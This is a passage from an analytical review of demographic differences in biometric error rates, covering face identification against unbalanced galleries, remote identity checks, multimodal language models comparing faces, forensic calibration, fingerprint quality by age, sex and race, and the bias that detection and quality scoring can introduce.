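3. The chance that he matches nobody is the product of the two, about 0.913. His chance of at least one false match is therefore 8.7%.

The same steps give 1.9% for a woman who is not in the gallery. Her risk is less than a quarter of the man's, even though the algorithm is equally accurate for both.

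NIST (2022) derived a shortcut for small rates, which is to multiply the number of people in each group by the false match rate against that group and add the results. For the man, this gives 9,000 × 0.00001 + 1,000 × 0.000001, or 9.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

Real algorithms usually have higher false match rates for women, and the two effects can reinforce or offset each other. The right half of the table shows the same calculation with the false match rate between two women multiplied by four.

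| Gallery | Woman's risk, equal rates | Man's risk, equal rates | Woman's risk, fourfold rate between women | Man's risk, fourfold rate between women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 5.4% | 5.4% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| 9,000 men, 1,000 women | 1.9% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 men, 9,000 women | 8.7% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 1.9% |

In the mostly male gallery, men face a higher risk than women, even though the algorithm is four times worse at telling women apart. In the mostly female gallery, a woman's risk is 16 times a man's.

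Drozdowski and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they ran ArcFace, an open-source face recognition system, on photographs of about 13,000 people from MORPH. The false match rate was almost four times higher between women than between men, and about ten times lower between the sexes than within them. With a balanced gallery, women had more false hits. The risk of a false hit was nearly equal for the two sexes when the gallery was 75% male, and higher for men when it was 90% male. The formula somewhat overestimated both risks but predicted the ratio between them very closely. The study covers only one algorithm, one database and one covariate, sex, but the formula applies to any groups and any modality, as long as the system compares the probe with every entry.

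A group that is a minority in the database can still get more false positives than the majority if the algorithm is bad enough at telling its members apart. In a worked example by NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in ten million between men. Multiplying each group's size by its false match rate gives an approximate false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 20% for women and 0.8% for men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 women and 8 men will match somebody.

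Group size also affects how to read NIST's own results. Its current identification test searches for application photographs in a gallery of border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions. The largest of the eight groups, East Asian women, has 94,115 people, and the smallest, West African women, has 10,675. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the FPIR for East European women is 0.2%. In the examples on its slides, the rate is about 200 times higher for East Asian women and about 19 times higher for West African women. At the higher rate, roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women who are not in the gallery return a false match. However, the gallery also contains far more East Asian women to match. Dividing each rate by the number of people in the group, as NIST does to estimate the underlying false match rate, changes these ratios to about 60 and 50. For another algorithm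 in the examples, no group's FPIR is more than three times that of East European women.

### Search algorithms that do more than compare

Many algorithms run a search as a series of verifications, so testers can measure the false match rates between groups once and use them to calculate the risk of a false positive in any gallery. NIST describes two common exceptions. Some developers adjust each score using the other scores in the same search, so the result depends on who else is in the database. Others arrange the gallery as a graph or index, so the algorithm can find likely candidates without comparing the probe with every entry. With some search algorithms, false positives hardly increase as the gallery grows, contrary to what this calculation would predict.

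The same departures may reduce demographic gaps. Grother and colleagues were the first to report on demographic differences in identification algorithms. According to a NIST annex, they set thresholds at which white men had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%, 3% or 30%, and compared the other groups with white men. The searches used a database of 1.6 million US mugshots. Black women had more false positives with many algorithms, but not all. Grother and colleagues detected no false positive gaps in some developers' algorithms, including Idemia's and one from NEC that was on many measures the most accurate they had evaluated. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) relayed their finding that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

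Idemia still advertises this. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest identification test, including searches of a gallery of 12 million people, and was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. The announcement gives no figure for the remaining gap. Identification systems can therefore avoid large gaps, but the figures for the UK's Police National Database showed that buyers can't assume theirs does.

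Verification results therefore cannot replace identification tests, even when a company sells both products under one name. A fair verification algorithm can produce unequal risks when used with a demographically unbalanced database, and a search algorithm can remove gaps found in its verification counterpart.

### Whether large gaps matter when errors are rare

Soon after the 2019 report, defenders of the technology argued that critics had mistaken large ratios for large risks. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed out that nearly all the false match rates between people from the same or different countries were below 1%, except for Somalia. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* adds that only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group in the mugshots. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation,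 a think tank, focuses on the best algorithms. It reports that at one threshold, seven of them had the same false positive rate for white men, Black men, Asian men and white women. Several had rates of 0.003% or less for Black or Asian women, compared with 0.001% for white men.

The 1% standard for false match rates is too lenient. NIST's usual threshold allows a rate of 0.003%, so an algorithm could be 300 times worse for some group and still pass. The ITIF figures are much stronger evidence, because a threefold gap at such low rates would make little difference to someone unlocking a phone. They also support the point that the choice of algorithm matters more than any average across algorithms.

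NIST replies that false matches at these rates add up when a system searches many people. At a rate of 0.003%, searching 100,000 people from the probe's own group would produce three false matches on average, so the operator needs a stricter threshold, and the gap may differ at that threshold. If 10,000 East European women and 10,000 East Asian women, none of them in NIST's test gallery, walked past a camera that searches it, and their pictures were as good as the test photographs, the algorithm with the 200-fold gap would wrongly flag about 20 of the first group and 4,000 of the second. The algorithm whose gaps are at most threefold would flag no more than about 60. A real watchlist would usually be much smaller than this gallery and would therefore produce fewer false matches.

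The consequences of errors depend on who comes before the camera. NIST contrasts a pharmacy that checks the identity of staff dispensing drugs with a stadium that screens its visitors. The pharmacy makes a few hundred one-to-one checks a day, almost all of them on the right person, so there are few chances for a false match. The stadium makes tens of thousands of searches a day, almost all of them for people who are not on its list, and any false match may lead staff to stop an innocent visitor. Grother said in NIST's 2019 news release that a false negative on a phone usually means one more attempt, whereas a false positive in a search can put somebody on a list for investigation.

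In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after finding that its system had generated thousands of false matches. Kotwal and Marcel cite a Black person in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match, though one arrest cannot show that a demographic gap caused the error.

The industry's argument therefore holds for verification with a good algorithm and few impostors. It applies to large searches only if someone has measured the gaps in error rates between demographic groups and set the threshold accordingly. Suppliers often recommend a threshold based on trials with their own test population, which may differ greatly from the customer's. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR). This reduces false positives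 in that group, but the system will then miss more true matches in every group.

### Remote identity checks

A remote identity check can reject somebody because of the camera, the document check, the test for a live face or the face comparison, so testing the comparison algorithm alone can miss the cause. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, tested five complete products. The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people, who tried all five in random order at home on their own phones. The study uses animal names for the products to keep the vendors anonymous.

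| Product | Legitimate users rejected | Margin, percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black; darker skin tones (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | none reported |

To calculate the margin, Fatima and colleagues resampled the participants 1,000 times and recorded the largest chance deviation in any group each time. They call a product inequitable if a group's rejection rate lies outside the margin around the overall rate. This guards against false alarms when a study compares many groups, but it can also miss sizeable differences, so "no inequity found" is a fairer description of these results than "equitable". Badger could reject 22% of one group, against 14% overall, and still count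 as equitable. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people, and its rejection rate was close to the upper limit for three more products.

The study also leaves out people who gave up partway, who may have had the most trouble. Most importantly, it measured only how often legitimate users were rejected. NIST found its largest gaps in false matches, but this study doesn't show whether an impostor could more easily pass as a member of one group than of another.

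### Language models that compare faces

In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland showed pairs of faces to nine open models that accept both images and text. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both pictures showed the same person, and used the rating as a similarity score. One model gave only two different ratings, so its ratings could not serve as similarity scores.

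The other eight were much less accurate than ordinary face recognition. The most accurate of them, FaceLLM-8B, was the only one specially trained on faces. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, and guessing would give 50%. FaceLLM-8B's rate was 5% on IJB-C, a benchmark with many images of each person, and 29% on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has fewer images per person.

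The group with the most errors depended on the benchmark. On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest equal error rate on Caucasian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. On RFW, all eight did worst on African faces. FaceLLM-8B, for example, had an error rate of 35% on African faces and 21% on Asian faces. Ovis1.5 had the most even false match rates on RFW, but only because it was guessing for every group.

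These results are too unstable to establish which groups such models disadvantage. The IJB-C sample had only 670 comparisons between African faces, including mated ones, so a false match rate of 0.1% would produce less than one false match on average. The researchers also used a single prompt, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Still, the results are reason enough not to assume that findings about ordinary face recognition apply to these models.

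### Faces as evidence in court

Critics have faulted NIST for testing on photographs that are too good to represent uses such as forensic examination, where an examiner may compare a suspect's photograph with a still from a security camera. NIST answers that false positive gaps appear even in good photographs, but concedes that researchers have not fully established whether poor photographs widen or narrow those gaps. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, examined this question with one commercial forensic system and seven open-source ones.

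Courts increasingly want the result of a face comparison as a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no. A ratio of 1,000 means the similarity score is 1,000 times more likely if the two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Software learns to convert scores into ratios from pairs of pictures whose identities are known, a step called calibration. If pictures of different people from one group tend to score higher than pictures of different people in general, a calibration based on all groups together will overstate the evidence against a suspect from that group.

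Few databases have enough security-camera images across enough groups, so Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and rendered them as passport photographs, everyday scenes, camera stills and video. The groups hardly differed on the passport photographs. On stills and video, people of South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean ancestry had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while Europeans had almost none. A single calibration for all groups made likelihood ratios too high for those three groups and too low for Europeans, and the extremes differed by more than a factor of five. The most accurate system on stills had the largest gap between groups on video.

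The passport result conflicts less with NIST's findings on good portraits than it seems to. Geradts removed artificial people whose reference photographs looked too alike, and those are the pairs most likely to produce false matches. The image generator was also biased, making West African faces so alike that this filter removed 70% of them, compared with 26% of Northern European faces. Using a second generator halved the gaps in likelihood ratios.

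Geradts therefore repeated the analysis on two sets of real faces with six of the open-source systems. The bias was mostly in the same direction as before. White faces had a false match rate less than a fifth of the average in both sets, and the single calibration understated the evidence for them. In one set, likelihood ratios for the most and least favoured groups differed by a factor of about 6 to 15, depending on the system. In RFW, whose images are clearer, they differed by a factor of about 2. The evidence for Asian faces was slightly overstated in the first set and slightly understated in RFW.

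Calibrating separately for each group did not improve overall accuracy, and it would require the court to accept a classification of the suspect by ancestry. Geradts also tried rescaling each score by how strongly the same image resembled a panel of 600 other faces, which requires no demographic labels. The version that used only the 100 closest faces roughly halved the gap on artificial video, but on real surveillance images it gave 4–7% of pairs of different people a likelihood ratio above 1, which would count as evidence that they were the same person.

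## Fingerprint quality and comparison

Researchers have studied demographic differences in fingerprints mainly through image quality. Unlike face cameras, most fingerprint scanners require people to press a finger on glass, so image quality depends on the size of the finger and how dry or worn its skin is. These traits vary with age, sex and occupation.

### From the finger to a quality score

A fingertip has raised ridges with furrows between them. Pressing it on a scanner flattens its curved surface, and the ridges that touch the glass appear as dark lines, as NIST explains in its guidance on contactless devices. At many visa offices, people press four fingers at once, producing an image called a slap. The usual resolution is 500 dots per inch.

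Software then thins the ridges to single lines and marks the points, called minutiae, where a ridge ends or forks. A minutiae matcher aligns two prints and scores how well these points correspond. Some newer matchers instead use a neural network to make a template of the whole print, as face recognition does. Poor images make both kinds of matcher less accurate. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, write that variations in pressure distort or blur a print and that dry or wet fingers give poor contrast.

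Galbally and colleagues distinguish the identifying detail in a finger from the part of it that a scanner records. The international standard on sample quality calls the first "character" and the second "fidelity". In practice, quality means how accurately a system is predicted to recognise the print. The usual measure is NFIQ 2, an open-source program started by NIST that scores each print from 0 to 100. These predictions can be less accurate for one group than for another.

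Several mechanisms could link quality to demographic groups:

- Women and children have smaller fingers with thinner, more tightly packed ridges, which a 500-dot scanner may not fully resolve.
- From about the age of 45, skin loses collagen, becomes drier and less elastic, and makes poorer contact with the glass. Kleidermacher and colleagues add that this can raise false rejections among elderly people. Arthritis can make it harder to place the fingers.
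- Manual labour wears ridges down. Nobody seems to have measured how much of any difference between men and women comes from their jobs, and the largest recent study of quality did not record occupation.
- Very young and very old people may have trouble following instructions, according to ISO/IEC.

### Infants, children and older adults

The ridge pattern forms before birth and keeps its arrangement for life, but a newborn's ridges are very fine. In the trial *Biometric recognition of newborns and young children for vaccinations and health care*, researchers enrolled babies and tried to recognise them 15 to 30 days later. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the false non-match rate (FNMR) for a single finger was 23% for babies enrolled in their first three days of life and 4.0% for those enrolled later. Averaging the scores of four fingers reduced these rates to 7.7% and 0.63%.

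Better scanners also help. Galbally and colleagues describe a 2017 Michigan State University study of 309 children aged up to five. The study used a standard scanner and a custom one with two and a half times the resolution. Its main conclusion was that children's prints contain all the detail that recognition needs, as long as the images are sharp enough.

Growth is a separate problem, because a child's old print no longer fits the larger finger. In 2019 a team at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, compared almost 70,000 pairs of prints from children aged 5 to 16, taken one to seven years apart. The minutiae had moved apart evenly in all directions, so software can correct for growth by scaling up the old print.

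Much of this work depends on government records. The Portuguese passport service helped with Schumacher's *Study on Fingerprint Recognition for Children* (2013) for the Joint Research Centre. Drozdowski and colleagues also list a study by Preciozzi and colleagues that used a national identity database with prints from people of all ages, from newborns to adults. Such records are large and realistic, but they contain only the information the issuing office needed.

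In *A Study of Age and Ageing in Fingerprint Biometrics*, the Centre's broadest study, Galbally and colleagues used more than 400,000 impressions from over 250,000 fingers of identity card applicants aged 0 to 25 and 65 to 98. Print quality rose quickly until the age of 12, and elderly people had worse prints than children. The data included nobody aged 26 to 64, so the researchers estimated quality at those ages by fitting a line between the two groups. The records also did not include sex.

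Galbally and colleagues filled both gaps in a 2024 study of ten prints from each of 15,942 people from 34 countries who applied for Swedish visas between March and May 2022. Trained staff at 115 offices used the same model of scanner, so differences in equipment are unlikely to explain the results. NFIQ 2 scores were stable from the age of 12 until 45 or 50, then fell steadily, and people over 65 had very poor prints.

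These figures probably understate the difficulty. If a print was poor, staff captured it again, up to three times, and kept the best score for each finger. A busy border post or a phone may not allow as many attempts. The researchers had only the scores, not the images, so they could not compare prints. Evidence that older people's prints match less well comes from smaller studies, such as those by Modi and colleagues in 2006 and 2007.

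Galbally and colleagues see a risk of age discrimination from failures to capture or enrol fingerprints. The FNMR would not include these failures under the ISO/IEC convention.

The study's results on individual fingers are good evidence that the scanner affects quality scores as well as the skin. A person's age and sex are the same for all ten fingers, yet the fingers' scores differed considerably. Thumbs scored highest, followed by index, middle, ring and little fingers, and right hands scored higher than left. Thumbs are placed on the glass separately from the other fingers, while in a four-finger slap it is hard to control the pressure of each finger. The little finger is the most awkward to place because of the wrist. Most people are right-handed, which may explain the difference between hands, but the records did not include handedness. Galbally and colleagues suggest using a curved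 or angled plate, or capturing fingers one at a time, which would be slower.

### Men and women

In the visa data, men's prints scored 59 on average and women's 49. Women's scores also varied more, and a larger share of their prints were poor. The gap was about the same at every age except 12 to 14, when boys and girls scored almost equally.

Galbally and colleagues argue that a small print contains as much identifying detail as a large one, packed more tightly. They blame scanners and software designed around the fingers of adult men, and propose testing this with 1,000-dot-per-inch scanners and processing adapted to finer ridges. The near-equality between boys' and girls' prints at ages 12 to 14 fits their explanation, since their fingers differ least in size at that age. But twelve-year-olds' prints were already as good as adults', even though their fingers are smaller than grown men's,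 so size may be only part of the explanation.

Lower quality scores do not necessarily mean more errors, as the two conflicting studies of sex in the 2020 survey suggested. A 2019 study by Marasco found many more low-quality images from women than from men, but higher accuracy for women.

The most detailed comparison is in *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition*, where Akash Godbole and colleagues tested VeriFinger, a commercial minutiae matcher, and DeepPrint, a neural network. Their larger dataset came from the arrest records of 15,468 people, and the smaller one from 1,014 people who used a single type of scanner. They set both matchers' thresholds for a nominal FMR of 0.01%. Converting their match rates to FNMRs gives these results.

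| Data and matcher | FNMR, women | FNMR, men |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest records, VeriFinger | 0.42% | 0.45% |
| Arrest records, DeepPrint | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Smaller set, VeriFinger | 0.0% | 0.24% |
| Smaller set, DeepPrint | 7.8% | 4.2% |

The gap in the last row is in the opposite direction from the first three, and all four gaps are small enough to be due to chance, given how much the rates varied when the researchers resampled their data. Women in the arrest records had lower NFIQ 2 scores than men, as in the visa data, but neither matcher rejected them more often. Godbole and colleagues conclude that NFIQ 2 may itself be biased.

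Alternatively, the scores may be accurate but differ mostly in a range where matchers work well. A matcher with an FNMR below 0.5% fails only on the worst prints, so a ten-point difference in the average may hardly affect it. In either case, if an office requires a new capture whenever a print scores below a fixed value, women will have to repeat the procedure more often, whether or not their first prints would have matched.

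### Black and White subjects

Studies of race are much rarer. In a 2015 study of repeated fingerprinting over time, Yoon and Jain reported that race and gender had a negligible effect on the scores of mated comparisons. Godbole and colleagues, including Jain, object that this result does not settle whether error rates differ.

Their own study is still the main source on race. It covers four groups, and the table shows the results from the arrest records.

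| Group | People | FNMR, VeriFinger | FNMR, DeepPrint | FPIR, VeriFinger | FPIR, DeepPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 762 | 0.34% | 4.70% | 8.04% | 2.35% |
| Black men | 5,594 | 0.32% | 5.65% | 6.80% | 1.85% |
| White women | 1,195 | 0.47% | 7.97% | 13.45% | 4.90% |
| White men | 7,917 | 0.54% | 8.82% | 8.35% | 3.00% |

Both matchers falsely rejected White people more often than Black people. The overall rates were 0.53% versus 0.32% for VeriFinger and 8.7% versus 5.5% for DeepPrint. The training data does not obviously explain this, since DeepPrint was trained on roughly equal numbers of Black and White people's fingers. Women supplied only about 9% of its training fingers, yet in the arrest records it did no worse on women than on men.

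The last two columns show false positive identification rates (FPIR) from searches of a gallery of about 102,000 fingers. These results begin to fill the gap on fingerprint identification in the 2020 survey. White women had the highest FPIR with both matchers, at two to nearly three times the rate for Black men.

The gallery makes these figures hard to interpret. It contained 100,000 fingers from people of unknown race and sex, so the number from White women is unknown. For each group's searches, Godbole and colleagues added prints from the other three groups and the mates of 200 of the probes, so the gallery differed slightly between groups. Prints from the same group may resemble each other more than prints from different groups, as faces do, but this study did not test that. If they do, the make-up of the gallery could have produced part of the gap.

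Godbole and colleagues conclude that more accurate matchers are less likely to show bias. This holds for the difference in FNMR between White and Black people, which is 0.2 percentage points for VeriFinger and 3.2 for DeepPrint. But the ratio of the two groups' FNMRs is about 1.7 for VeriFinger and 1.6 for DeepPrint. VeriFinger, the more accurate matcher, therefore made far fewer errors, but they were about as unevenly distributed. Two matchers are also too few to establish a trend.

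*SLAPBench* (2026) gives newer figures on race. It tests whether general-purpose models that accept images and text can compare slaps. Two of the five models performed close to chance. For Gemma, one of the other three, the equal error rate was again lower for Black people (4.4%) than for White people (18.3%). But the Black group had only 34 mated pairs, from 17 people, so each pair accounts for about three percentage points. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, separated every mated pair from every non-mated pair in all groups, and *SLAPBench* attaches a warning to this result because it is so perfect. There were too few Asian people to analyse.

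### Image quality as an explanation

Godbole and colleagues also conclude that poor images explain most of the differences between groups. They show examples of failed comparisons in which one print is blotted or has a large gap in the middle. They calculate that the difference between White and Black people would disappear if 13 more of the 9,112 mated scores from White people had been above VeriFinger's threshold. From this they infer that the differences depend on factors unrelated to a person's demographic group.

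At an FNMR of 0.53%, only about 48 of the 9,112 scores for White people fell below VeriFinger's threshold, so turning 13 of those rejections into matches removes more than a quarter of the group's errors. This lowers the FNMR for White people by 0.14 percentage points, to about 0.39%, which is still above the 0.32% for Black people. Equal rates would require about 19 fewer rejections. Saying that the gap would "disappear" must therefore mean that it would no longer be statistically significant.

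The VeriFinger gap was arguably not statistically significant. Godbole and colleagues drew ten random resamples of their data, calculated a match rate for each, and applied a t-test as if the ten rates were independent observations. Resampling adds no new people, so this makes the results look more certain than they are, and with enough resamples almost any gap would appear significant. The paper also describes the standard test for comparing two proportions. Applied to the published rates, that test gives a value of about 1.9, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The simplest reading is that the gap may be due to chance, in which case there is no need to explain it by image quality.

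DeepPrint's racial gap, by contrast, easily passes the ordinary test, with a value above 7. Closing it would mean changing about 290 scores, too many for a handful of blotted prints to explain. This calculation concerns only mated pairs, so it does not apply to the false positives in the searches.

The researchers do not show that quality explains DeepPrint's gap. They would need to show that White people's prints were worse and that the gap shrinks among prints of equal quality, and they do neither. They describe only one group difference in quality, between women and men, and the group with the lower scores did no worse. They would also need a measure other than NFIQ 2, which they suggest is biased, because they could not use a biased measure to establish that two groups' prints are equally good.

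One group can be wrongly rejected more often than another even when print quality explains the whole difference. Suppose 10% of the prints in group A are poor, compared with 5% in group B, and the matcher wrongly rejects 5% of poor prints and 0.1% of good ones in both groups. The FNMR is then 0.59% for group A and about 0.35% for group B. The matcher treats equally good prints alike, but people in group A are still rejected 1.7 times as often.

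How to interpret the gap depends on why group A has more poor prints. If one police station had a dirty scanner and happened to arrest more people from group A, the gap comes from how the data were collected and would not appear elsewhere. But if group A is older and has drier skin, age affects recognition by lowering print quality. The large age studies suggest the second case for elderly people, whose scores fall steadily with age even when trained staff repeat the capture. The evidence supports lower scores for women, but not more rejections. Nobody has established that quality differs by race.

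"Unrelated to demographics" is therefore too strong a conclusion to draw from a finding about quality. Researchers could test this by capturing each person's prints several times, on more than one scanner, and recording age, skin moisture, ridge spacing and occupation. If a gap between demographic groups disappeared with a better scanner, the remedy would be to replace the equipment.

### Contactless capture and skin tone

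One proposed remedy is to avoid the glass. Contactless systems photograph the fingers, in a dedicated kiosk or with a phone, and convert the photographs into images that resemble ordinary prints. Galbally and colleagues suggest this could help older people but say it needs testing on a dataset that includes them.

Photographing fingerprints introduces problems such as blur, uneven focus and variable light. Most existing databases also consist of contact prints, in which pressure has stretched the skin, so a contactless print has to be matched to an image captured differently. Using several fingers improved accuracy in NIST tests, according to Biometric Update's *Contactless fingerprint biometrics accuracy improves with multiple fingers, NIST report shows*.

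Skin tone is more relevant when fingerprints are captured with a camera than with a contact scanner. A contact scanner mainly records where the ridges touch the glass, whereas a camera records light reflected from the skin, and melanin absorbs some of that light.

Berti, Nasrabadi and Dawson (2022) made the most direct test in *Investigating the impact of demographic factors on contactless fingerprints interoperability*. They captured fingerprints from 500 people with two contact scanners, two contactless kiosks and two apps on two phones. They used a commercial Innovatrics matcher to compare the images with slaps from one of the contact scanners, and measured melanin in each person's palm with a reflectance sensor.

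The accuracy measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The better kiosk reached 0.993, about the same as the 0.994 for two contact scanners, while the phones ranged from 0.913 to 0.968.

On the contact scanners and kiosks, people with the darkest skin, in the highest of five melanin ranges, had the highest average match scores, and those in the lowest range had among the lowest. The pattern was less regular on the phones, but the highest range again did as well as the others or slightly better. Berti and colleagues cite an earlier study of phone captures that found no noticeable effect of melanin, and another in which Caucasians did better than other people with the right index finger but worse with the right thumb.

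These results agree with the direction of the racial gap in the arrest records but only weakly support it, since only 10 of the 500 participants were African American, while 379 were Caucasian. Berti and colleagues suspect that the small number of people at the extremes caused the differences, because scores tend to be higher in smaller samples. But a small sample does not by itself raise an average, although it does make it less reliable. The study also compared average scores rather than error rates, so it cannot show whether any group faced more rejections or false matches. With 441 participants under 30 and only three aged 60 or over, it provides almost no evidence about the older people whom contactless capture is supposed to help.

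In a master's thesis, Berti (2023) tested three matchers and examined skin colour with the best two. The effect of melanin depended on the matcher. Redder skin improved performance, and lighter skin lowered it for the most accurate matcher. Equal error rates were 3.0% to 7.6% for contact prints with the best matcher, 3.4% for the best contactless device and 8.7% to 22.1% for phones. The choice of device therefore greatly affects everyone's chance of an error, and a demographic gap that is negligible on a good kiosk might matter on a poor phone app.

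Skin tone is difficult to measure. In Berti and colleagues' data, the melanin range for Caucasians included the full ranges for East Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern participants, so comparing ethnic groups would be a poor test of the effect of pigment. Marasco and Cruz Junior (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Pigment-Aware*, using finger photographs of 100 people. They calculated each person's individual typology angle, a dermatological measure that combines skin lightness and yellowness. Angles above 55° mean very light skin, and those below −30° mean dark skin.

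Marasco and Cruz Junior's examples from the Asian and Asian American group have skin tone angles from −65° to 90°, nearly the whole scale. But they took the photographs with an iPhone in varying light, without calibrating the colours. They acknowledge that angles rarely exceed 80° and that very low ones often come from shadows, so some of this spread is measurement error. Palms and fingertips are also naturally lighter than other skin, so a skin tone label based on the face or forearm may overstate the differences that a fingerprint camera records. Marasco and Cruz Junior did not test recognition, and they say the influence of skin tone on contactless fingerprints has not yet been systematically evaluated.

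Some studies record skin tone but have too few dark-skinned participants to analyze its effect. *Biometric linkage of longitudinally collected electronic case report forms* field-tested fingerprint software for health research. The software correctly matched 95% of mated pairs from 202 people, of whom three had dark skin and eight had medium-dark skin.

NIST is well placed to supply larger numbers because it still tests fingerprint technology. *NIST tests show progress on key challenges in fingerprint biometrics capture* (Burt, 2026) reported new results in September for contactless capture and for the software that separates the fingers in a slap. But while NIST publishes results by demographic group for faces, it appears to publish none for fingerprints.

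## Detection, quality scoring and attack detection

A face recognition system can reject a genuine user before any comparison takes place, by failing to detect her face, judging the image quality too poor, or flagging her as an attacker. Under the ISO/IEC convention, these failures do not count towards the false non-match rate (FNMR).

Suppose 1,000 genuine users from each of two groups try to pass a gate once.

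| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Face not found | 2 | 10 |
| Picture rejected as poor | 8 | 50 |
| Flagged as an attacker | 10 | 60 |
| Reach the comparison | 980 | 880 |
| Wrongly rejected by the comparison | 10 | 8 |
| Reported FNMR | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Turned away in total | 3.0% | 12.8% |

Judging by the FNMR, the gate works slightly better for group B, although it turns away more than four times as many people from that group. The early exclusions may have lowered group B's FNMR by removing the people with the worst pictures. Scoring failed extractions as zero, as Grother and colleagues do, would include the faces not found and raise the rates to 1.2% and 2.0%, but it would still leave out the quality and attack checks, where most of the difference arises.

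Testers can avoid this by counting everyone who attempts the process, as Fatima and colleagues largely did with complete identity checks, but a single overall rate does not show which step failed.

### Finding the face

The 2020 survey listed no study of bias in face detection. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (from Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and three academic ones on 66,662 photographs from four public datasets. They degraded each photograph in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect or digital distortion at five strengths, and ran the detectors again on the five million resulting images.

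The datasets lacked verified face positions, so Dooley and colleagues treated each detector's output on the clean photograph as correct. A detector scored lower if the box it drew around a face in the degraded photograph did not closely overlap the box it drew in the clean one.

By this measure, the detectors always did worse on the oldest people than on the middle-aged. They did worse on men in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and worse on women in four, whereas face recognition usually does worse on women. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair may make women's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this.

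Only one dataset had labels for skin type, and on it all six detectors did worse on darker skin. The gap shrank to zero in dimly lit pictures, but it should have widened there if the cause were simply that dark skin reflects less light.

These results show whose face detections change most when a photograph is degraded, not how many people a gate fails to detect. If a detector misses a face in the clean photograph, the method has no box to compare and records no error. A slightly shifted box lowers the score even if recognition would work just as well with it. The main analysis also leaves out race, although one of the datasets has labels for it.

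### How software scores a face picture

*Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias* (Terhörst, Kolf et al., 2020) examines four quality scorers. One is a commercial product from Neurotechnology, and the company does not disclose how the product works.

Two others, one by Best-Rowden and Jain and one called FaceQnet, learn from the results of comparisons. A recognition model compares each training picture with another picture of the same person and with pictures of strangers, and the picture gets a label:

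quality = (mated score − average non-mated score) ÷ standard deviation of the non-mated scores

The quality label is the number of standard deviations by which a picture's score against the same person exceeds the average score against strangers. If a picture scores 0.8 against the same person, and strangers score 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the label is 6. With the same stranger scores, a blurred picture that scores 0.4 against the same person would get a label of 2. The scorer then learns to predict the label from the picture alone.

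The fourth scorer, SER-FIQ, needs no training. It makes 100 templates from one picture, randomly switching off parts of the recognition network each time. If the templates hardly differ, the network's reading of the face is stable and the picture scores well:

quality = 2 ÷ (1 + e^d), where d is roughly the average distance between the templates

Identical templates give a quality of 1, and an average distance of 1 gives 0.54.

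At least three of the four scorers therefore depend on a recognition model and can inherit its bias. To test for this, Terhörst and colleagues first measured the bias of two open recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. The table gives some of the models' FNMRs at an FMR of 0.1%. The ethnicity figures come from a dataset of about 1,200 people, and the age figures come from another of about 2,200.

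| Group | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| Asian | 33.9% | 6.6% |
| Black | 31.3% | 6.4% |
| Aged 0–2 | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| Aged 4–6 | 64.0% | 13.2% |
| Aged 15–20 | 89.8% | 10.3% |
| Aged 25–32 | 28.4% | 5.3% |
| Aged 60 and over | 11.3% | 1.7% |

These rates are far higher than a passport gate would have. The ethnicity dataset includes faces in profile, on which FaceNet had an FNMR of 31%, compared with 0.4% on frontal faces, so most of the errors behind the ethnic gaps probably involve pictures that no gate would accept. FaceNet's rate was higher for people aged 15 to 20 than for infants, which suggests that something besides age affected the age results.

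Terhörst and colleagues then gradually raised the minimum quality score and recorded which groups' faces were excluded. Filtering with SER-FIQ, the best predictor of recognition errors, disproportionately removed Asian and Black faces and young children. Best-Rowden and Jain's method gave Black faces much lower quality scores when it used the ArcFace recognition model, although 80% of the faces in the method's training data were Black. This is good evidence that the bias came from the recognition model, not the scorer's training data.

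The other two scorers did not follow this pattern. The commercial product kept the ethnic proportions roughly steady, and FaceQnet gave its highest scores to Asian faces. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that the groups with more recognition errors also get lower quality scores. In their results, this holds for young children with all four scorers, but for Asian and Black people with only two.

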